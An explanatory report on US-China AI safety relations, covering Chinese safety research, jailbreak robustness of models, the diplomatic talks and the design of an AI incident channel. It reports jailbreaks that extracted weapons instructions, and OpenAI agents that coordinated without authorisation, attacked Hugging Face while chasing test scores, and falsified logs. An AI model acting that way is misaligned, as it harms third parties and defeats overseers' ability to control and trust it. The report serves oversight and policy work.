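Chinese research on the dangers of frontier AI has grown quickly. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published its *State of AI Safety in China* report in July 2026 and keeps a database of papers. Labenz reports that the database shows a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026. He estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. That range is too wide to show how far behind China is, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality. But Chinese researchers study similar subjects to Western researchers, including models that copy themselves and models that behave differently when they detect a test.

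A lack of money may limit AI safety work in China more than attitudes do. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* says that independent AI safety groups there have almost no funding. Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes it hard for a billionaire to finance an organisation that sets its own agenda. The research therefore happens mostly in universities, and few graduates can make a career of it.

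Safety reporting looks more common when one counts companies than when one counts models. According to Labenz's episode, five of ten companies publish safety evaluations. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%. Results for nine of those 31 were available by launch.

The two counts can both be right, because a company that publishes one evaluation satisfies the first even if dozens of its other models have no published results. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not let results for a main model count for its other sizes and versions. The 857 also include 116 research models. Companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for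 American developers. A more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would judge and handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Labenz says the Chinese signatories never published theirs, which he considers a real failure. His best guess is that Chinese companies and officials both see standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. He adds that Anthropic, which did publish a framework, has since dropped its firmest commitments, which required certain precautions in response to certain findings.

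If Labenz is right about the reason, we would expect the Chinese government to have written the missing standards itself. It has begun to describe the risks but has not yet created the duties that would replace a company's framework.

### How strong are the safeguards?

Chinese models are generally easier to misuse than the best American ones. Concordia AI runs a website that plots the capability of 47 frontier models against their safety in five areas, including cyber attacks, biology and loss of control. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research group, studies how easily users can get around a model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Labenz says both rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the hardest to break, followed by Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and then Chinese models. Their agreement is somewhat more credible because Concordia AI is in Beijing and had no obvious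 reason to favor American companies.

Smaller tests show how large the gap can be. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that in late 2025 its researchers got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give accurate instructions for making anthrax and several explosives. On Qwen, they used a trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier. They needed about five minutes, while the UK's AISI has reported that some models take up to seven hours to break. When they tried just one of the same prompts on OpenAI's models, the company closed their accounts. More recently, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, AISI found that a user could get past DeepSeek's cyber safeguards by asking again.

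In some cases, such tests probably examine only the model and miss the monitor that a company puts on top of it. But China Media Project also tested DeepSeek on the company's own website, where its "risk control system" was presumably running, and still got through. So at least one major service fell short of China's own standard, which applies to the service rather than the model alone.

A stronger reply is that the American average depends heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. Labenz says that without these two, most of the difference between the countries would disappear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also supports this. Its reviewers grade companies on their practices as well as their models, and Anthropic came first overall. xAI, DeepSeek and the French firm Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place. xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh since the previous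 edition, while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth.

In talks between the governments, an American official who presents OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards as the national standard is describing what two companies have chosen to do, and neither Washington nor those companies can promise that xAI will do the same. A Chinese official has more power over companies but can point to fewer safeguards so far. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has argued since 2024 that safety and capability should rise together along a "45-degree line". Labenz found that Chinese researchers largely accept that their country is below that line.

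### What Washington is willing to limit

The Trump administration has mostly left AI companies to regulate themselves. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that no comprehensive federal rule requires them to disclose safety incidents publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several anyway. China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but it does not require public disclosure either.

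Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States keeps presenting itself as the leader on AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework for AI. Labenz thinks Xi's July speech sounds hawkish on safety next to what US Vice President JD Vance said in Europe about AI. That is a fair comparison of the speeches, but China's safeguards are weaker than America's.

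Washington's position shifted during 2026. In June, Trump issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, they place AI safety firmly within national security. This framing helps explain how an administration hostile to regulation can still worry about AI, since it can support measures against hackers, terrorists and foreign rivals without accepting general limits on what American companies build.

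The same approach makes cooperation with China harder, because treating AI safety as part of national security makes China a threat as well as a possible partner. In Shanghai, Xi complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI and put their own security above that of others (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, official Xinhua version). Sheehan takes this as a dig at the United States. Yet Chen's list puts AI firmly within Chinese national security too.

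### Both governments refuse to slow down

In September 2026 both governments faced Amodei's call, "We Must Pace the Frontier", for American laboratories to slow down. Washington and Beijing both said no, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A Vesti.bg headline attributes to Trump the claim that fear of AI is a hoax.

China rejected the proposal largely through state media. China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, said it looked reasonable but had a hidden agenda, because Amodei's recommendations would cut China off from advanced American hardware and know-how.

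The Global Times had a point. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's advice to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down. To Beijing, this looks like a plan in which China falls further behind before everyone becomes safer. Schaefer interprets China's position as taking AI risk seriously but not accepting that its own progress is the problem.

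Amodei also says that the United States, acting alone, can slow down by no more than its lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed would overtake it. If the lead is four to eight months, as most of the tests suggest, American companies could delay by at most that long unless China slowed down too.

Washington may be unwilling to slow down for even a few months. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people there how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Several wanted tighter export controls and measures against distillation first. Qian thinks the obstacle is largely psychological. American models have stayed ahead on general benchmarks, but people in Washington still worry that China has a hidden advantage, or that it is winning in so many other areas that the United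 States must not lose in AI. If so, a larger lead would not by itself make Washington more willing to slow down.

Slowing AI development can be discussed publicly in China. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. He said that current safety methods will probably not work on superintelligence and that countries should slow the race to build it, as Colville reports in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (2026). But Zeng wanted countries to coordinate the slowdown through Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Party seems able to tolerate a slowdown as part of a Chinese plan for global governance, but much less able to accept one proposed by an American chief executive who also wants to restrict China's access to chips.

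### Where the two lists overlap

Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but some thirty countries signed it, so it reveals little about either government's priorities. Bessent's topics for the new dialogue are more specific. He wants to discuss how to respond to autonomous agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

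The overlap is clearest on agents. China's September framework covers systems that take resources without permission or get around their safeguards, which is close to Bessent's first topic. Engineers in both countries also face the problem. Colville finds that Chinese laboratories' technical papers describe agents that exploit network access and sometimes crash internal systems because they pursue a high score instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI identified the same pursuit of a high score as a main cause of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes Chinese authors who warn that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and who think only China and the United States have the means to lead a response.

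The two governments have moved closer on biological weapons. A Chinese white paper on arms control had warned about the risk of combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and weapons uses, but did not discuss AI's role in biological or nuclear weapons. By September 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged the combination of AI and biology as a risk, along with loss of control.

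Cyber attacks are harder to count as a shared risk. Chen's six risks include attacks on critical infrastructure, which Washington fears too. But they also include foreign intelligence services extracting sensitive data, for which the United States is an obvious suspect, and limits on technology exports, which the United States openly imposes.

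## What have the official talks agreed so far?

Washington and Beijing share worries about AI but have agreed on only a few lines of text. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, they made one statement about human control of nuclear weapons, set up one dialogue on AI and promised one channel for incidents. The talks began under Biden, lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025, and resumed in 2026 largely because of one American AI model.

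### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times describes this as the first high-level discussion between the two countries about the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that Washington and Beijing needed an emergency line for AI. The leaders did not set one up, but they authorised their officials to hold talks the following year.

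The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 produced no agreement. A large American delegation wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. According to four people who attended, the Chinese officials treated this danger as academic and quickly turned to US export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

Oddly, a leader who had seemed keen on an emergency line sent officials who dismissed the emergency. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offers two explanations. One is that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The other is that they cared less about AGI than Americans did, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. The second fits Xiaomeng Lu's account of Beijing's thinking while Chinese models lagged.

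Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He also does not think it fell behind by choice. Leaders of top Chinese laboratories have complained openly that they lack computing power. If Remler is right, the Chinese officials may have understood the American worry but decided it was more useful to discuss chips.

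Sullivan and Remler both worked for Biden, and a Chinese participant would probably give a different account. Export controls were the American AI policy that affected China most, so leaving them off the agenda would have seemed strange to Beijing.

### What the Peru statement covers

Biden and Xi had more success in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, an idea private experts from both countries had already discussed. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that this was "a breaking of the seal" because the two governments had shown they could act together on AI.

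The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newspaper paraphrases it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That would cover the whole system connecting a leader to the weapons, including the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the software that interprets their data, and the networks that carry orders.

Suppose an AI system analyzes radar data and reports with 95% confidence that missiles are on their way. The president has ten minutes and no independent way to check, and orders a launch. The country has kept its promise because a human made the decision, even though almost everything the president knew came from the AI. An error in the system could therefore start a nuclear war without anyone breaking the agreement.

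The statement also does not define human control. A president might approve in advance a launch that a computer would carry out if an attack killed the country's leaders. A human would still have made the decision, but perhaps years earlier and without knowing the circumstances. On other military uses of AI, the two leaders said only that their countries should develop the technology prudently and responsibly, even though an AI-directed attack with ordinary explosives on a rival's missile silos could also lead to nuclear war.

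The statement provides for no inspections, notices or exchange of data, so it gives neither side a way to check on the other. Organic transparency also helps little, because neither military publishes how its nuclear warning software works. Analysts might learn something from exercises or from what officers write, but a breach could easily stay hidden until a crisis.

The promise also probably did not require either military to change its plans, since few leaders would want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war. That made it a sensible place to begin, but it shows little about whether the two governments would accept a promise that required them to give something up. Because the promise was a political statement rather than a treaty, much depended on whether the next American president would take it up.

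### The lapse in 2025

Sullivan says he advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they took a far more hands-off view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. His account deserves some caution because he is describing how his political opponents treated his own project, but the new administration's priorities support it. After Trump and Xi struck a deal in South Korea in 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and an end to retaliation against American chipmakers first among China's commitments.

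The lack of interest went beyond the White House. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. They saw AI as a winner-take-all race, so their priority was to go faster.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and within weeks American officials and much of the industry saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and hospitals. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing was alarmed too, and that the two sides had quietly discussed reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Remler says many Chinese AI specialists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair".

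A senior US official said before the trip that the White House hoped to use the leaders' meeting to "open up a conversation" and had not yet decided how formal the channel should be. Beijing's aims at this stage are less clear.

Bessent said in May that the two countries were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected Google and OpenAI to produce similar leaps in capability. The Treasury was already working with the eleven largest American banks to patch their systems, which may help explain why a Treasury secretary, rather than a diplomat or a scientist, became the main American voice in AI talks with China.

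Bessent also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He wanted to build American practices and values into the guardrails and then spread them worldwide. In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

These remarks make it look as if the United States is interested in talks only while it leads, and its lead may be only a few months. They also resemble the trap that Sullivan says Chinese officials fear, in which the United States offers safety measures that keep China in second place. Chinese officials can read Bessent's interviews too, even if he may have meant to reassure Americans who dislike any talks with Beijing.

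The summit did little for AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that AI was only lightly discussed and that neither government's account explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The two leaders did charter a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) also announced that Xi would visit Washington in the autumn, which gave officials a date to work towards.

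### The September talks in New York

On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit. The teams also discussed AI at the meeting, which was the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this discussion the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism. The earlier Geneva meeting was not part of the trade talks.

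The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stan and Berkowitz both report that Bessent concentrated on setting up the channel. The Chinese account is much less detailed. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges on trade as candid, in-depth and constructive, but has only one sentence on AI, which says that the teams discussed it.

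Putting AI into the trade talks has advantages. Bessent and He meet often, have their leaders' attention, and can make bargains that cover several subjects at once. The trade talks are also at least a suitable place to discuss export controls, which the Chinese side raised in Geneva with people who had come to discuss something else.

But the same arrangement makes AI safety easier to use as leverage. If the trade talks break down over minerals or chips, the AI talks could stop with them, even though the danger from a runaway agent would not have changed. Finance and trade officials also need help from people who understand how AI systems fail, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether any such experts took part.

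### Two texts from one summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met Trump for talks at the White House on the 24th. Trump said beforehand that they would discuss "security, technology and super intelligence", while Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. During the talks, Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, as Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports. He presumably had export controls in mind.

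The governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints its main points. Xinhua published the Chinese list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of the eight items.

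| Subject | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such item; the text says "AI" throughout |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" the China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
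| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | They agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the names, the texts match closely enough to suggest that officials negotiated the wording together. They have the same purpose and channel, and almost the same date. Neither text defines an incident, identifies who will lead the dialogue, or commits either country to act on the risks discussed.

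The disagreement over names is mostly harmless. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House says both leaders agreed to his term. China's foreign ministry politely avoided contradicting Trump without adopting his word. It said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, and that the two sides should work towards consensus as the technology develops, according to NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*.

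Both governments probably have the same thing in mind despite the different names, since Trump clearly means AI in general. But the names could still cause trouble if someone read them literally. The American text would then set up a channel for incidents that cannot yet happen, because no known system is superintelligent in researchers' sense of the word, while the Chinese text would cover a failure of today's agents. When officials write the rules for the channel, they will need a definition that does not depend on either name.

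The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment of" is harder to interpret. The White House describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese wording could describe a plan. But both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place. This was probably the New York meeting, which China's commerce ministry had called a first dialogue two days before the lists came out.

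Each government also mentioned matters that the other may have preferred to leave out. According to the White House text, Trump argued for arms control negotiations between the United States, Russia and China. The Chinese list omits this, so it looks like an American request that China did not accept. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That is stronger than the agreed text, in which the two sides only exchange views.

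### What exists and what officials have only floated

By the end of September, the two governments had discussed AI once under the trade talks, and both had announced a dialogue to continue that discussion. Both had promised in writing to hold the next exchange and set up the incident channel, but they had not yet done either.

Other ideas had only been suggested by officials on one side. Neither Bessent's guardrails for the most powerful models nor the American proposal to limit alerts to national security threats appears in the September texts. Wang suggested joint prevention of misuse, but no document explains what the two countries would do together. An official can suggest an idea to test the other side's reaction or to please an audience at home, and then drop it without breaking any commitment.

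The Trump administration also set limits on what the dialogue could become. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Around the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to keep its lead. Both positions allow for an exchange of views but conflict with any dialogue that would limit American models.

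In prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide.

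The part about testing is the most useful addition to the September texts. Testers who share their methods can reveal a good deal about what they fear and what they can measure, often without handing over the model. Sharing methods would also give technical experts something specific to discuss. But Bessent was describing what the United States expected, and China had not publicly promised to exchange any such information.

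In the speech, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents, as the White House had announced six weeks earlier. He did not indicate that the line was working or that the two sides had decided which incidents would require a call.

### The militaries' own talks

The two militaries hold separate talks. In September they agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua, and a military group on crisis communication met on 2 and 3 November.

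The published commitment is relevant to the risk of accidental escalation, though it does not mention AI. If an autonomous drone strayed and fired on a ship, the officers in charge would need to tell the other side quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. The AI incident channel came out of talks led by finance and trade officials, and the September texts do not specify which of the two lines a government would use then.

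### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Both texts from September had included a promise to hold another AI exchange by the end of November, which The Korea Times had taken to mean the leaders' meeting itself. Bessent had said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

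The timing was poor, because Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days earlier and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who sat beside Trump at the meeting, run departments that helped draft the new restrictions. So Bessent, whom Trump had put in charge of building trust on AI, also led a department that was helping to limit China's supply of chips. A government can restrict sales and still want warning of accidents, but his two roles probably make his assurances harder for Beijing to believe.

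The Chinese account, in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), covers AI in a sentence or two. Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence", which makes AI sound more like a business opportunity than a danger. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but it is unclear from the account whether the plan will cover AI.

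It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The Chinese account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, and the press reports from Shenzhen describe no session of the dialogue or result from one. Washington had not published its own account by 20 November. If the governments count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, it happened on schedule, but the meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan, so it cannot have left much time to discuss how to test a model. No separate meeting of officials has been confirmed.

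Officials have said more publicly about the Board of Trade than about the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi chartered the board in May and put it into operation in September. According to Ng, it held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Ng also reports that China's commerce ministry announced the meeting on the day of the Shenzhen summit and said a working group on agriculture would meet soon. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy to build trust. That may fully explain the silence about the AI dialogue. Officials may also have met privately about AI, which would be normal for a sensitive subject but wouldn't reassure anyone who wasn't there.

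Bessent claimed that the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, which goes far beyond the Peru statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Taken literally, his claim would include a ship's automatic defences against incoming missiles. Neither military is likely to have accepted this after an hour's discussion, and Xi's published remark about human control does not mention the military.

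The Peru statement therefore remains the firmer commitment, although it covers much less. Both governments included it in their own accounts of the meeting, so each can quote it back to the other. A Chinese official could deny that Xi agreed to Bessent's version, or accept it but mean something different by "involved". Ng reports that the leaders expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which is their next chance to put Bessent's version in writing.

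## How would a US-China channel for AI incidents work?

In September, both governments promised an incident channel, which each government's text covers in one sentence. A week after those texts came out, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. So the two countries had agreed to have a channel before agreeing how to use it. As late as 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The published accounts of the Shenzhen summit did not provide these details either.

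A warning reaches the other country only if each of several steps succeeds. A company must notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government. Government officials must then decide that the other country needs to know, and reach someone there who understands the message and can act on it.

### From the company to its own government

The September texts do not mention companies, although companies hold most of the evidence. The records of what an AI agent did are usually on its developer's servers, and the developer may have no reason to look at them until somebody complains. Sometimes the evidence is in the other country. Bessent told Axios that Moonshot's model, Kimi, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If he is right, an American company may have known about a Chinese leak before the Chinese government did.

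Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires reporting of serious cybersecurity incidents, but the United States has no comprehensive federal rule on disclosing AI safety incidents. Bessent described US government reviews of new models as voluntary and said the people at the laboratories have to accept responsibility.

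In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, say they think AI risks are growing too fast to delay the channel until domestic reporting systems are mature. They accept that a government with limited insight into its own companies could confuse the other side. Their position seems right for at least one use of the channel, because a government that cannot reliably send warnings can still receive a question from abroad and pass it on to its companies.

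### Which incidents would count?

Triolo thinks one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy. His example is an AI system that accidentally attacks a hospital's computers and forces the hospital to close.

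Suppose an American AI agent enters a closed part of a Chinese statistics website, reads a few tables and leaves. Triolo's trigger would require a message, while Chan's would not. A low threshold like Triolo's could produce so many messages that officials stop reading them carefully. A high threshold, such as serious harm, would delay the warning until it was too late to prevent that harm.

Elmgren and Koh try to avoid this delay by using the word "endangers" in their definition of an incident. They define it as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent large-scale response. The definition leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. It fits misuse by non-state groups and malfunction, two of the three kinds of risk that Tsinghua CISS suggests for the dialogue. The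 third, systemic risk, often builds up slowly and would suit an ordinary meeting better than an alert.

The low and high thresholds could also serve different purposes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a US government workshop, separates continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports of particular incidents. Officials could put the statistics website incident on a monthly list and reserve urgent alerts for cases like the hospital incident. A list would also help catch patterns, such as ten harmless break-ins by the same model, which may be more worrying than one that does some damage. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, want any definition of an incident to cover patterns.

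*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria anywhere for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination, so the US and China have no agreed rule to copy.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks a message about either kind of incident should quickly reach both leaders if it affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

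A government that has caused an accident usually wants the other side to know it was an accident, but one that has ordered an attack wants to hide it and won't report it honestly through any channel. Elmgren and Koh would therefore use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state. They would still use this one for attacks by criminals and terrorists, since both governments fear such attacks.

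In the first hours, nobody may know whether an attack was an accident, a crime or the work of a government. A rule that covers only accidents would keep the two governments from using the channel when they most need to talk. It would be safer to base the threshold for using it on what has happened to the victim and determine the cause later.

### Who would answer, and what would they read?

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, named Bessent and the vice-premier He Lifeng as leaders of the AI dialogue and gave 27 November as the date of its next session. No other report confirms that the session took place. Neither man is likely to be available at all hours or to know how to interpret an AI agent's logs. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff.

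It is not obvious which agencies should run the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute on frontier AI, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or discussing risks with other countries. China has a similar problem with its many ministries and security agencies.

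Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from CAISI, which has testing agreements with the major laboratories. The State Department has experience running such an office because it already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which handles messages about nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with help from the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead because it has the technical staff. This arrangement looks better than leaving the job with the Treasury, though neither government has adopted it and Bessent might not want to give up the role.

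No public text describes a message format either. Elmgren and Koh would limit messages to technical facts and exclude accusations and intelligence. They point to existing templates, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A useful first message might give the time the incident began, the systems affected, whether the AI is still running, what the sender has done to stop it, and a person to call. It should also list what the sender does not know, because early reports are often wrong.

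The least developed part of the channel is what happens after one side alerts the other. The September texts commit the two sides to communicate, but not to stop an agent, help a victim or investigate. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would write shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would be useful even if the two sides disagreed about blame, because officials could learn whether their messages had arrived and been understood.

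### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. METR, an American group that tests AI agents, investigated what went wrong and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done.

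The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another American safety group, published detailed reports on 26 August.

For four days, the public knew about an attack that OpenAI had not yet traced to itself. Both companies are based in the United States, so no government had to wonder whether another state had attacked it. But in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model had already entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally, which presumably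 made the explanation easier to accept.

### If the target had been a Chinese hospital network

Now suppose that the agents had broken into a network of Chinese hospitals on the same dates, that some hospital computers had stopped working, and that investigators had traced the attack to servers in the United States.

| Date | What the Chinese side would know | What the American side would know |
|---|---|---|
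| 11–13 July | Hospital computers are failing | Nothing |
| 16 July | Somebody broke in from American servers | Only what China has announced or asked |
| 20 July | Nothing more, unless somebody tells it | OpenAI knows that its agents were probably responsible; Washington knows if OpenAI has told it |
| 26 August | What the published reports contain | The same reports, and perhaps more |

Even with a perfect line between the capitals, the American government could not have sent a truthful warning between 13 and 20 July, because no American knew there was anything to warn about. Chinese officials would have had a damaged hospital network, false logs and a trail leading to the United States. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, already counts attacks on critical infrastructure among the main AI risks, and his colleagues might well have suspected an American intelligence agency.

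The delay could also have been longer than in the real case. Hugging Face announced the breach publicly, which let every AI company check its own systems. China does not require public disclosure, so a hospital or ministry might have kept quiet while it investigated.

The most useful early message would therefore have been a question from Beijing. On 14 July a Chinese official could have sent the times of the attack and the server addresses, and asked whether any American company recognised them. CAISI could have passed the question to the laboratories the same day. OpenAI might have found the agents several days sooner and contained them before they did anything else.

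An American message on 20 July could still have helped engineers repair the hospitals' systems faster, by identifying which systems the agents had entered and which records to distrust. It could also have informed Beijing, before Chinese leaders settled on a response, that a company's experiment had gone wrong and that nobody in Washington had ordered it. But it could not have helped the patients whom the hospitals turned away in the meantime. If OpenAI had kept the discovery to itself, Beijing might have learned the truth only from the reports in August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

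### What the Cold War lines could do

The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 solved a simpler problem than a channel for AI incidents would have to. It gave the two leaders a faster way to reach each other, using written text rather than speech. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph company's messenger to carry their dispatches, according to an article in Lawfare.

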